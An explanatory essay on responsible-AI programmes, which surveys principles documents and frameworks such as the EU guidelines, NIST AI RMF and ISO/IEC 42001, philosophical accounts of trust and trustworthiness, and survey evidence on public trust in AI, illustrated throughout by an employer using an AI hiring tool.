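# Trust, accountability and societal impact in responsible-AI programmes

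## What responsible-AI programmes are and what they promise

Responsible AI is an umbrella term for the practices that organisations adopt to keep their artificial-intelligence (AI) systems safe, fair, useful and working as intended. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, defines it similarly and divides it into fourteen dimensions, from privacy and robustness to energy use. A responsible-AI programme is the set of principles, roles, procedures and tests that an organisation uses to try to keep its AI systems within ethical and legal limits. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, defines an AI system broadly as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which includes simple scoring models as well as chatbots.

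Suppose an employer receives several hundred applications for each vacancy and buys a tool from a software vendor to help sort them. The tool scores every application against the job description and recommends a shortlist to a recruiter, who decides whom to interview. The applicant did not choose the tool, may not know that the employer uses it, and loses the chance of a job if the recommendation is wrong.

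In AI governance, the vendor that builds the system is called the developer, and the employer that uses it is called the deployer. Either may have a responsible-AI programme. The recruiter works within the employer's programme, while the applicant belongs to neither organisation.

### How the principles multiplied

Few organisations had published ethical principles for AI before 2016, but many did afterwards. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched for such documents worldwide and found 84, of which 88% dated from after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 of them and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States and Britain, and none came from an African or South American country.

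Later counts are higher. Researchers at the AI Ethics Lab in Boston found 117 documents from 2015 to 2020, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviews 200, and *Responsible AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, reports over 160 sets of principles. The compilers used different criteria for what to include, so these figures do not show growth over time.

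Jobin and colleagues thought organisations were responding to public fears about lost jobs, biased decisions and malicious use, but also wanted to shape the ethics of AI to suit their own priorities. Critics suspected companies of offering soft policy to escape regulation.

The 84 documents name many of the same principles. Transparency appears in 73, justice or fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appears in all of them, and they agree less on the details. They seldom define responsibility or accountability, and they differ on who should answer for what an AI system does, variously naming developers, designers, "institutions" and "industry". Programmes now routinely promise social benefit and trust, but doing good appears in only 41 of these founding documents, usually without a definition, and trust in only 28.

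The list of shared principles depends on who draws it up. *Responsible AI* cites an analysis by Luciano Floridi and colleagues that found convergence on beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability, but beneficence and autonomy each appeared in fewer than half of the documents that Jobin and colleagues reviewed. The most common complaint, which *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* repeats, is that the principles are too vague to guide anyone. For example, an employer who has promised to be fair still does not know which test to run on a hiring tool.

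### The documents organisations still build on

A few texts went beyond general principles or gained enough official backing to last. Stanford HAI could link each of its fourteen dimensions to at least one of three documents: the European Union's ethics guidelines, the US risk management framework and the OECD principles. It also often drew on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, and on a UNESCO recommendation.

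The European guidelines came from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission had appointed. It had 52 members from technology companies, NGOs and universities, as CSER, a Cambridge research centre whose co-founder was one of them, reported at the time. The group put out a draft in December 2018, drew more than 500 comments and published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. Trustworthy AI, in the definition that ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines* reproduces, is lawful, ethical and robust. The group translated this into seven requirements:

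- human agency and oversight: people stay in control of what the system does to them and can step in
- technical robustness and safety: the system copes with unexpected circumstances and does not harm anyone
- privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal information and looks after its data
- transparency: people can understand the system and get an explanation of its decisions
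- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system treats individuals and groups equally
- societal and environmental well-being: effects on society and the environment count, as well as effects on users
- accountability: someone is responsible for the system and its outcomes, and mechanisms exist to make sure of it

*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) connects requirements of this kind to four underlying principles: respect for human autonomy, fairness, explicability and the prevention of harm. It also describes the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), the checklist that accompanies the guidelines. Organisations use ALTAI to assess their own systems, which makes it easy to adopt but means the assessment is not independent.

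The American counterpart is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, wrote it for voluntary use in any sector and sorted the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Its chapter on trustworthiness, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), has seven characteristics of its own:

- valid and reliable: objective evidence confirms that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it keeps performing under the expected conditions
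- safe: under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: it resists attack and unauthorised use, and recovers from unexpected events
- accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, without which nobody can hold anyone to account
- explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system reached an output and what that output means for their purpose
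- privacy-enhanced: its design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over facts about themselves
- fair, with harmful bias managed: its makers and users deal with bias in institutions, in data and algorithms, and in human judgement

NIST treats validity as the foundation for the other items on its list. A hiring tool whose scores are unrelated to job performance is a bad tool, however well the vendor encrypts the data. The European list has no separate heading for whether the system works, but it does have headings for human oversight and the well-being of society, which the NIST list lacks. NIST also warns that a system may give balanced predictions across demographic groups and still shut out people with disabilities.

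The characteristics also conflict. Where data is sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, and the loss can affect fairness. According to NIST, analysis can reveal and measure such a trade-off, but resolving it takes a judgement about values. The organisation should make that judgement openly and be able to justify it.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the AI Risk Management Framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST is now revising version 1.0 of the framework.

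The OECD principles date from May 2019 and are the first intergovernmental standard on AI. They now have 47 adherents and consist of five values for trustworthy AI and five recommendations to governments. The values are inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. A 2024 revision gave more weight to safety, privacy, intellectual property and the integrity of information, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

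ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which the international standards body ISO (2023) describes as the first of its kind. It specifies how an organisation should set its AI policies and objectives, carry them out, check the results and improve. Davies (2024) explains in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* that any organisation that wants a certificate has to follow the standard's clauses. But the standard concerns the organisation as a whole, and ISO says that it does not go into the details of specific AI applications. A vendor's certificate therefore tells an employer that the vendor has an orderly process, but not whether the tool recommends the right people.

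When asked in 2025 which rules influenced their responsible-AI work, 60% of the organisations in Stanford HAI's report named the General Data Protection Regulation, a binding EU privacy law that was not written as an AI framework. Fewer named ISO/IEC 42001 (36%) or the NIST framework (33%).

### The parts of a programme

Organisations build their programmes from similar parts, whatever their principles. *Responsible AI* borrows a scheme that sorts these parts into structures (an ethics board, an AI officer), procedures (impact assessments, audits) and relations (training, talks with the people affected). Regulators work with similar lists. The OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, wrote a framework for its examiners with headings for permitted use, risk classification, governance, vendors, testing, documentation, monitoring, internal audit and reporting. The framework uses the term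 "SI", for "super intelligence", throughout. A presidential order of 29 September 2026 required federal agencies to use that term, though existing legal definitions remain unchanged for now, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name*.

The parts might fit together as follows at the employer with the hiring tool. The company has a principle that it treats applicants fairly. It makes one person, say the head of recruitment, the tool's owner, with the authority to stop its use. The request to buy the tool triggers a review, in which colleagues from outside the recruitment department record the tool's purpose and assign it a risk class. They set stricter requirements for it than for software that books meeting rooms, because it affects people's livelihoods.

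Tests come next. In Stanford HAI's example of good practice, a team sets its accuracy target and failure thresholds before launch. Setting them early matters because a team that has already seen the results can nearly always find a threshold that the tool passes. Someone then documents the version, data, test results and the name of whoever approved the purchase, so that an outsider could reconstruct the decision two years later. Monitoring continues while the tool is in use, since jobs and applicants change and a vendor update can invalidate earlier tests.

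Reporting means giving the findings to people who can act on them, usually managers and the board, and sometimes a regulator. It is easy to leave out applicants. Stanford HAI says including them would involve the employer telling applicants that it uses AI, explaining the main factors, having a person review every adverse decision and giving applicants a way to ask for reconsideration.

Buying a tool splits these tasks between the employer and the vendor. Neither can run a full programme alone, because the vendor knows how it built the model and on what data, while the employer knows the jobs and sees who applies. Unless the contract obliges the vendor to share its test results, the employer's documentation will be incomplete.

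### Three reasons for having one

An organisation may run a responsible-AI programme because it has a duty to the people its systems affect, because the law requires it, or because it benefits the business. ISO promotes its standard on all three grounds, listing ethical use, support for legal compliance and a better reputation among the benefits. These reasons often support the same action. For example, a hiring tool that overlooks good candidates is unfair to them, may expose the employer to legal claims and wastes the employer's money.

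Suppose the employer's tests show that the tool rarely recommends people who have been out of work for more than a year, and that no law forbids this. Someone who starts from ethical duty will ask whether these applicants deserve a fair hearing and, if so, will want the tool repaired or dropped, even at a cost. A compliance officer will check whether the law protects the long-term unemployed, find that it does not, and file the result. Someone who starts from commercial advantage will ask who is likely to notice. The vendor's customers are employers, and rejected applicants buy nothing from either firm. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, read roughly 100 guidelines and found that the corporate ones tend to stress the trust of clients, consumers and users, groups that do not include these applicants.

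The legal reason is only as strong as the law. More countries are adopting responsible-AI frameworks, but many remain unenforceable or weakly implemented, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). Where the law does bind, it may require different paperwork from the voluntary ISO/IEC 42001. Digital Policy Alert records that EN 18286:2026, a European quality-management standard written for the EU's AI Act, became applicable on 14 October 2026. A vendor might follow the European standard to satisfy the Act and seek ISO certification because customers ask for it.

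*Responsible AI* argues that companies go wrong when they treat business value and responsibility as a trade-off to optimise, and that they should instead see a lasting tension that needs continual management. That is probably a fair description of life in a large company, but it does not tell the employer what to do about the long-term unemployed. Somebody has to decide which reason takes priority, and if the programme's founders never did, whoever controls the budget will tend to decide.

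### The promise taken apart

Organisations tend to promise that responsible AI will build trust, mitigate risk and benefit society, without separating these results. NIST expects that managing risks will make systems more trustworthy, which will in turn cultivate public trust.

Making a system more trustworthy may not lead people to trust it. Trust is an attitude of a person who depends on someone or something and accepts being vulnerable to it. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make such trust deserved, though whether a machine can have them is disputed. A vendor may greatly improve its tool without any applicant hearing of it, and a recruiter may trust a poor tool because it looks professional. Reinhardt criticises the guidelines for treating trust as something the trusted party can produce by itself, when the other party has to grant it and can take it back. Most of the guidelines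 also present trust as a way to get people to use AI and so realise its benefits, which assumes that the benefits exist.

The phrase "mitigate risk" doesn't specify whose risk. An employer that adds a disclaimer to its application form may lower its own chance of losing a lawsuit without changing the applicant's chance of being wrongly rejected. No measure removes all risk, so someone has to accept what remains.

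The benefit to society is the vaguest of the aims. In the documents they reviewed, Jobin and colleagues found beneficiaries including customers, "everyone", humanity, the planet and, in one case, "all sentient creatures". The hiring tool benefits the employer if it saves the recruiter's time. Society gains if people end up in jobs that suit them better, but if the tool only changes which of several equally good applicants gets the interview, it is hard to say what society has gained.

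| Aim | Question it raises | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Build trust | Do people rely on the system as far as it deserves, and no further? | Recruiters follow its good recommendations and overrule its bad ones; applicants who know how it works accept its use |
| Mitigate risk | Which harm became less likely or less severe, for whom, and who accepted the rest? | Error rates before and after a specific measure, against a threshold set in advance; a signed decision on the remaining risk |
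| Benefit society | Who is better off than without the system, and who is worse off? | A comparison with the previous way of hiring that includes the applicants who failed |

Neither a published set of principles nor a certificate on its own would satisfy any row of the table. Most of the evidence that would do so is private. The vendor has its test results, the employer knows whom the tool recommended and whom the recruiter hired, and the applicant usually has only the rejection.

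## What trust means and whether an AI system can deserve it

An applicant whose form goes through the hiring tool depends on the tool, the vendor that built it and the employer that uses it, but may not trust any of them. Philosophers have argued for some forty years about how trusting differs from depending, and the dispute over whether an AI system can be trustworthy depends on how they define that difference.

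### Trust and mere reliance

Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, borrow a definition of reliance as acting on the supposition that something will behave in a certain way. People rely on seat belts and heating systems in this sense. A recruiter relies on the hiring tool by reading only the applications it shortlists.

The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust involves more than reliance. Friends can betray those who trust them, whereas a shelf that collapses under a vase can only disappoint its owner (Katherine Hawley's example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). On Baier's account, we trust people when we rely on their goodwill, expecting them to take care of something because they wish us well and not out of fear or by accident. Someone who counts on a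 selfish colleague to act selfishly may predict the colleague's behaviour perfectly without trusting the colleague.

A person who feels betrayed looks for someone who owes them an explanation or an apology, while a person disappointed by a broken umbrella replaces it. If a hiring tool can disappoint an applicant but not betray them, then the tool has not wronged the applicant, though someone else may have.

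### What makes someone worthy of trust

Baier never defined goodwill. In the draft paper *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, Karen Jones points out that requiring goodwill is too narrow if it means friendly feeling, and nearly meaningless if it covers every decent motive. Jones instead calls B trustworthy towards A in some domain if B is competent in that domain and would treat the fact that A is counting on B as a compelling reason to act. A compelling reason can still be outweighed. A doctor can justifiably miss an appointment because of an emergency elsewhere, but not because they forgot about the patient.

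In Jones's sense of the phrase, people count on someone when they build into their plans an expectation that will leave them worse off if it proves false. Sometimes people have no choice but to count on an outcome they gravely doubt, as is the case for many job applicants.

Jones's account excludes some motives that produce good behaviour. A frightened subordinate tracks what the boss expects only to foresee punishment, and stops when the threat ends. Good behaviour that depends on self-interest also stops when the incentive does. Jones argues this against the theorist Russell Hardin, using Hardin's own example from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. An army officer and the merchant Trifonov both profit from lending out army funds. When the officer's posting ends, Trifonov keeps the money and denies that they had an arrangement. A vendor that fixes errors promptly while the employer's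 licence is up for renewal may be no more trustworthy than Trifonov. The applicant is in a worse position than the officer, because the vendor never needed the applicant's business.

Hawley based trust on commitment instead of motives. To trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it, while to distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. Suppose a colleague regularly brings too much lunch and someone else eats the leftovers. That person relies on the colleague but has no grounds for complaint on a day when there are no leftovers. If the two have come to plan their lunches together, however, the colleague has taken on a commitment, and the other person can reasonably expect an apology if left hungry.

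Hawley argues in *How to be trustworthy* that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments. The chapter *Trustworthiness* accepts the awkward consequence that people can be trustworthy whatever their motives, and can do so by promising hardly anything. Hawley (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, called this sort of over-caution a "clean-hands" vice. A vendor that writes only that its tool "may assist recruiters" has committed itself to almost nothing, so it can hardly break a commitment. Hawley's partial answer is that work and friendship commit people to taking on further commitments. An employer that invites job applications has arguably committed itself to considering them properly, regardless of any small print about software.

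Hawley would call a vendor trustworthy even if it kept every promise purely for fear of a lawsuit, but Jones would not. Hawley's account of trustworthiness is easier for a responsible-AI programme to use, since an outsider can check whether a vendor kept a commitment but can rarely check why. Jones's account is a better guide to what the vendor will do in situations the contract does not cover.

### Trust in the right places

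In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill says the aim should be for people to trust those who deserve it and refuse trust to those who do not. That means judging who is competent, honest and reliable. O'Neill calls simply increasing trust a stupid aim. The investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had plenty of trust.

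A judgement about whether to trust someone always concerns a particular task. O'Neill would trust a certain primary-school teacher to teach a class to read, but not to drive the school minibus. If a pollster asks about trust in teachers, a sensible person will want to know what the teachers are supposed to do. O'Neill therefore thinks opinion polls are a very poor guide to how much trust exists.

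An employer choosing a hiring tool has to assess both the tool and its vendor. Competence is mostly a property of the tool, and depends on whether the people it ranks highly turn out to be good at the job. Reliability depends on whether the tool works for both warehouse staff and accountants, and still works after the next update. Honesty can only concern the vendor, and depends on whether it discloses the groups for whom the scores predict performance poorly.

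Other people decide whether to trust an organisation, so O'Neill wants organisations to offer evidence that those people can use. Her example is a shop that takes back socks without asking questions. The shop makes itself vulnerable to its customers, which is good evidence that it believes its own claims. A vendor could similarly agree to refund the licence fee if the tool fails a test of the employer's choosing. The refund would go to the employer, so an applicant would need a different assurance, such as the right to have a recruiter reread the application.

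### The charge of nonsense

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the expert group that wrote the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI. He published an opinion piece the week the European Commission presented them, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre carries a shortened version as *Expert commentary*. Metzinger considered the guidelines the best in the world on their subject, but he called their guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because, he wrote, only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

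Zanotti and colleagues, who disagree, set out the reasoning behind this kind of objection:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or adheres to moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

On this argument, AI systems such as the hiring tool are neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. A swindler is untrustworthy, but neither term applies to the tool, just as colour terms don't apply to numbers.

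The philosophy paper *Trustworthy AI* argues that calls for trust in AI are incoherent if they assume the machine has human motives and negligent if they don't. Thi Nguyen proposes a kind of trust that doesn't depend on motives, in which to trust something is to stop questioning it, as a climber stops thinking about the rope. People can trust a machine in this way, but the paper argues that nobody who deploys a system for sorting people should, because such systems can reinforce existing biases.

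Baier noticed a related difficulty with trust between people, which she called a "fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A recruiter who rereads every application that the tool ranked low is using the tool without trusting it in Nguyen's sense. Responsible-AI programmes tell organisations to keep checking their systems, which means not trusting those systems in this sense.

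Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, warns that people who call an AI system trustworthy risk treating it as a moral agent and assigning responsibility to something that cannot bear it. The people and institutions that design, deploy, audit and maintain the system may then escape proper moral and legal scrutiny. Joanna Bryson, whose argument Freiman reviews, compares software firms with carmakers. When a self-driving car crashes, its maker has to answer for it, and Bryson sees no reason to treat other software differently. Nobody needs to trust the machine if investigators can trace responsibility back to humans.

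A rejected applicant might ask why, and the recruiter might reply that the company uses a trustworthy AI. The recruiter may be sincere, but the reply doesn't tell the applicant whom to complain to or what the employer wants from the tool. Metzinger warned that good, robust AI will make an unethical organisation more effective at behaving unethically. For example, a robust tool would help an employer that wanted to avoid hiring older workers.

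Deroy (2023), in *The Ethics of Terminology*, likewise warns that describing AI in human terms in official documents could shape public opinion for the worse. Freiman describes no case in which a company escaped blame because people called its system trustworthy, so the danger is plausible but undemonstrated. Freiman also expects the phrase "trustworthy AI" to remain in use despite criticism, since legislators and companies have already adopted it widely.

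The second step of the argument holds for a tool that scores applications, but it may be weaker for AI agents that plan their own work. Jones wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". An agent that could recognise when someone was counting on it, and change its plans for that reason, would at least be a candidate under Jones's later definition. Zanotti and colleagues set such possibilities aside in 2023 because they considered artificial agents with full moral capacities to be only conjecture.

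### What the phrase could still mean

Zanotti and colleagues argue that trust in a machine doesn't have to copy trust in a person. "Reliable" already describes a system that performs well, but such a system can still treat people badly. Software for detecting skin cancer, their example, matches or beats specialists in tests, yet some of these programs do significantly worse on dark skin. They propose that a trustworthy system is reliable and also meets ethical demands such as fairness, reasonable transparency and human oversight. They think this has enough in common with trust between people to deserve the name, because in both cases reliability is necessary but insufficient, and someone who is vulnerable gets a guarantee beyond a good track record.

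Suppose a hiring tool's recommendations are sound for most applicants but poor for people who trained abroad, because it misreads their qualifications. An employer could truthfully call the tool reliable on average, but should not call it trustworthy.

The guarantee is the weak part. In an example from Zanotti and colleagues, someone climbs an old ladder while a coworker holds it, and the climber's guarantee is the coworker's duty not to let go. With an AI system, the guarantee is supposed to come from the values its makers built in. But a fairness constraint in software has no duty to anyone. If it fails, any duty to put things right falls on the vendor or the employer, as Metzinger would have said.

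They also respond to the worry about responsibility by arguing that humans would still shed it if people used the word "reliable" to cover the ethical demands instead. Engineers, they say, might then treat ethics as something to settle at the design stage. That may be true, but it shows only that using "reliable" has the same fault.

#### Commitments and functions

Hawley's idea of commitment lies behind a more exact proposal. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, builds on work by Jacovi and colleagues, who count a system as trustworthy if it fulfils explicit commitments that someone has set in advance. They call these commitments contracts. One contract might require accuracy above 90%. Another might limit the false-positive rate across demographic groups to 7.5%. Ferrario then describes how well a system keeps its contracts over time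 with a function, τ. In a toy case with a single contract for 90% accuracy, the function is:

- τ(t) = 1 if accuracy at time t is at least 0.9
- τ(t) = 0.5 if accuracy is at least 0.7 but below 0.9
- τ(t) = 0 if accuracy is below 0.7

The level can fall as conditions change and jump when the developer retrains the model, so an employer that tested the hiring tool in March cannot assume the result still holds in June.

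The toy contract would serve the employer badly. Suppose 300 people apply and 15 of them are suited to the job. A tool that rejects everyone is right about the other 285, which makes it 95% accurate. It meets the contract and τ equals 1, but the employer has nobody to interview. Another contract requiring the tool to find at least 12 of the 15 would expose the problem, but only if someone thought to add it.

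Designers typically write the contracts and can choose undemanding ones, which is a technical form of Hawley's clean-hands vice. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026), which takes up Ferrario's framework, allows latency (response time) to count as a trustworthiness contract. A tool could fulfil that contract by rejecting people quickly.

Ferrario links the contracts to the system's correct functioning, but notes that philosophers disagree about whether an artefact's function comes from its designers' intentions or its users' goals. The vendor may have designed the hiring tool to predict whom recruiters would invite, while the employer bought it to find people who would do the job well. If past recruiters favoured graduates of two universities, the tool functions correctly by the vendor's standard when it favours them too.

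Even so, this proposal is the most useful to a programme, because a tester can detect a broken contract. The only thing missing is who made the commitment, since a person or a company has to promise that a tool will meet its specification.

#### The people behind the system

Many critics hold that trust in a technology is really trust in people. In an example that Freiman cites, someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse really trusts the people who built and maintain it. *Trustworthy AI* also argues that trust belongs in the social system that manages the technology, and that this must be distinguished from trust in the technology itself, just as trusting a prison system differs from trusting a prisoner. Jones's 1996 account allows for trust in organisations, since it counts firms and government bodies among the things that have wills.

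This reading suits the employer, which knows the vendor and signed a contract with it. The applicant may never have heard of the vendor, but can instead trust the employer and perhaps a regulator or a court. Rieder, Simon and Wong, whom Freiman also discusses, would require such a system of people and technology to be reliable, to monitor its own limits and promises, to consider the interests of those who trust it, and to disclose how it works and who gains financially. They doubt that a ready-made label can achieve this without public involvement.

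*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) calls for even more involvement. It draws on African philosophical traditions, including the ethic of Ubuntu, to describe trust as a moral relationship that requires sustained collaboration with communities. Jones's definition gives another reason for this involvement, because nobody can respond to what others are counting on without knowing what it is. The employer may assume that applicants want a fast answer when most of them are counting on a person to read the form. It could find out by asking applicants, including those it rejected.

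Even a conscientious organisation will sometimes harm people in ways it could not have foreseen. *Trustworthy AI* compares an oncologist who is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 with a medical AI that is right in 990. The AI makes fewer mistakes, but they may be harder to foresee. Researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people would barely notice, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Nobody can be expected to anticipate every error of this kind, so some harm may be nobody's fault. The paper concludes that compensation schemes should not depend on finding someone to blame. An employer could apply the same principle by offering a second reading of any application on request, without requiring proof that the AI tool made a mistake.

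Placing trust in the people behind an AI system best addresses the worry about responsibility. "A trustworthy tool" can still serve as shorthand for a tool that meets commitments which identifiable people have made and will answer for.

### A name for everything good

Official documents rarely use the word "trustworthiness" carefully. Reinhardt studied roughly 100 AI guidelines, which she collected by merging the samples of five earlier reviews, adding documents they had missed and removing duplicates. She did not define trustworthiness in advance, because she wanted to see how the guidelines used the term. They linked it to transparency, robustness, explainability, non-discrimination, privacy, human rights and the good of the environment, and in one case to women's economic empowerment. No principle appeared in all of them. Reinhardt concluded that trustworthiness was becoming an umbrella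 term for everything people consider good.

The guidelines rarely treated a system's developer, trainer or training data as relevant, although an employer buying a hiring tool would want to know about all three. Only a few warned against trusting AI systems too much.

A list of principles this long stops being useful when the principles conflict. An employer that published its reasons for every rejection would be more transparent but would expose applicants' private details. Reinhardt argues that if no principle has priority, developers can pick the ones that suit them, and users cannot tell which ones they picked. She mentions shortening the list, ranking the principles strictly, or questioning whether the word "trustworthy" fits AI at all, but does not choose between these options. She also suggests that people may need institutions that organise distrust, through binding standards and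 mandatory audits, more than they need additional trust.

Researchers have not settled what trustworthiness means either, so the confusion Reinhardt found is not limited to the policy documents she read. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the 2018 to 2025 proceedings of AIES and FAccT, two major conferences on AI ethics. It found 241 papers that contained the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that contributed to understanding it. These papers covered seven themes, ranging from transparency and auditing to the human qualities that people perceive in AI systems.

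The reviewers also checked the 43 papers against the dimensions of trustworthiness in an ISO standard. Transparency appeared in 21 papers, but reliability and safety appeared in only three each. The near absence of reliability is surprising, because philosophers who disagree about much else treat it as the minimum for trust. The choice of conferences may explain some of this, since engineers often publish work on reliability elsewhere. Many of the papers also discuss accuracy, which is related to reliability.

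Measurement is the more serious problem. Mehrotra and colleagues found that researchers in the field confuse measures of trust with measures of trustworthiness. A questionnaire about how far recruiters trust the hiring tool measures the recruiters' attitudes, not whether the tool deserves their trust. Of the 43 papers, 34 gave no explicit method for verifying or validating their claims about trustworthiness, and five of the remaining nine used surveys.

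### Who trusts whom, to do what, on what evidence

Most philosophers take the basic form of trust to be "A trusts B to do X". A programme that promises trustworthy AI has to fill in those letters and add the evidence that A could use. At the employer with the hiring tool, the entries might look like this:

| Who trusts | Whom | To do what | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Vendor | Supply scores that bring suitable people onto the shortlist for this kind of job | Tests on the employer's own past vacancies, with results for each group of applicants, repeated after every update |
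| Employer | Vendor | Disclose the tool's known weaknesses and repair them | A contract with penalties, and tests by someone whom the vendor does not pay |
| Applicant | Employer | Consider the application fairly and correct mistakes | Notice that the employer uses a tool, the main reasons for a rejection, and a second reading by a person on request |

A hiring tool can deserve trust for one purpose and not for another. If it shortlists only people with conventional careers, the recruiter may be satisfied, since nearly everyone on the list can do the job. But an equally able applicant who was left off because they spent five years caring for a parent has good reason to object.

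Evidence is the hardest column to fill. Mehrotra and colleagues think vendors are unlikely to advertise the weaknesses of their own products, because that would cost them sales, so someone else has to do part of the testing. The evidence must also suit the person who needs it. The employer's analyst can work with a table of error rates. An applicant can do little with one, but can tell whether a named recruiter gave a reason for the rejection and looked at the form again when asked. Whether people adjust their trust when they have good evidence is a question for experiments.

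## What happens when organisations try to build trust

An employer that wants people to trust its hiring tool might show recruiters the vendor's certificate, put a warning above the tool's scores, or tell applicants that it uses AI. Researchers have tested measures like these, mostly on chatbots and financial advice. Whether a measure seems to work depends partly on what the researchers count as trust.

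### Asking people and watching them

Researchers can measure trust in an AI system by asking people what they think of it, asking whether they would rely on it, or observing what they do with its output. In the largest recent survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked the first two kinds of question and also asked employees how they use AI at work. They surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. On average, 58% viewed AI systems as trustworthy, but only 46% were willing to trust them, meaning to rely on a system's output or share information with it. Yet among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

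These figures are less stark than they look. The 54% who were not willing to trust AI include 19% who were neither willing nor unwilling. Of the 66% who had relied on unchecked output, more than a third had done so only rarely, so 42% of employees did it sometimes or more often. The survey also did not separate unchecked output in important work, such as contracts, from unchecked output in trivial tasks. Still, 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI, and people tend to under-report their own carelessness even in anonymous surveys.

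One part of the survey covered AI similar to the hiring tool. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one of four subjects, including AI that informs hiring and promotion decisions, and described the subject before asking questions. For hiring and promotion, 42% were willing to trust AI, compared with 52% for healthcare.

The samples of about 1,000 people per country matched the national population by age, gender and region, with some gaps among the over-65s. They could still differ from the population in other ways, and half of the respondents had a university education. The University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting and consulting network, paid for the survey, though the university team states that it worked independently. The team's advice that organisations can build trust by investing in AI governance suits KPMG's consulting business, so it is worth comparing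 with experiments.

People may rely on AI without trusting it for several reasons. Respondents had more faith in AI's ability to give accurate output and useful services (65%) than in its safety and ethics (52%), so someone may find a chatbot helpful and still worry about how their data is used. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) cites research in which operators left automation unused when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. By the same logic, a new recruiter who doubts a hiring tool may still follow it if they doubt their own judgement more. A recruiter with 300 applications to review in one afternoon may follow it because they have no time to question its recommendations.

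Trust and use can move in opposite directions. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues had also surveyed in 2022, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67% by 2024, while the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%. The researchers suggest that experience with AI's errors made people more realistic. That is plausible, but they did not measure the systems' accuracy, so they cannot show that people's trust moved closer to a justified level.

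Newer surveys suggest that attitudes have soured further, at least in the United States. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026. When Pew asked whether the growing use of AI made people more concerned or more excited and offered a middle answer, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% chose the middle answer. In 2021, concerned respondents to Pew outnumbered excited ones by only about two to one. Quinnipiac found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good than harm. The share of positive answers varied almost fourfold depending on the question, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

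Roser left out polls of online panels that anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did.

An employer can learn little about its hiring tool from even good surveys of this kind, because they cover AI in general. O'Neill's complaint about polls on trust in teachers applies to them for the same reason. Negative attitudes also do not keep people from using AI. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite their worries about privacy and trust.

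### How more trust can produce worse decisions

Calibrated trust, where people rely on a system as much as it deserves, is a more useful aim than high trust. Peters and Visser describe two ways calibration fails: overtrust, where a person relies on a system when it is wrong, and disuse, where a person ignores it when it is right.

Suppose the hiring tool gives a recruiter 100 yes-or-no recommendations about whom to interview, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation produces a right decision. The employer then adds a reassuring label to the tool, such as "independently certified", without changing anything else. The recruiter's decisions might change like this:

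| | Before the label | After the label |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed, out of 80 | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 12 | 2 |
| All recommendations followed | 76 | 94 |
| Right decisions | 80 | 78 |

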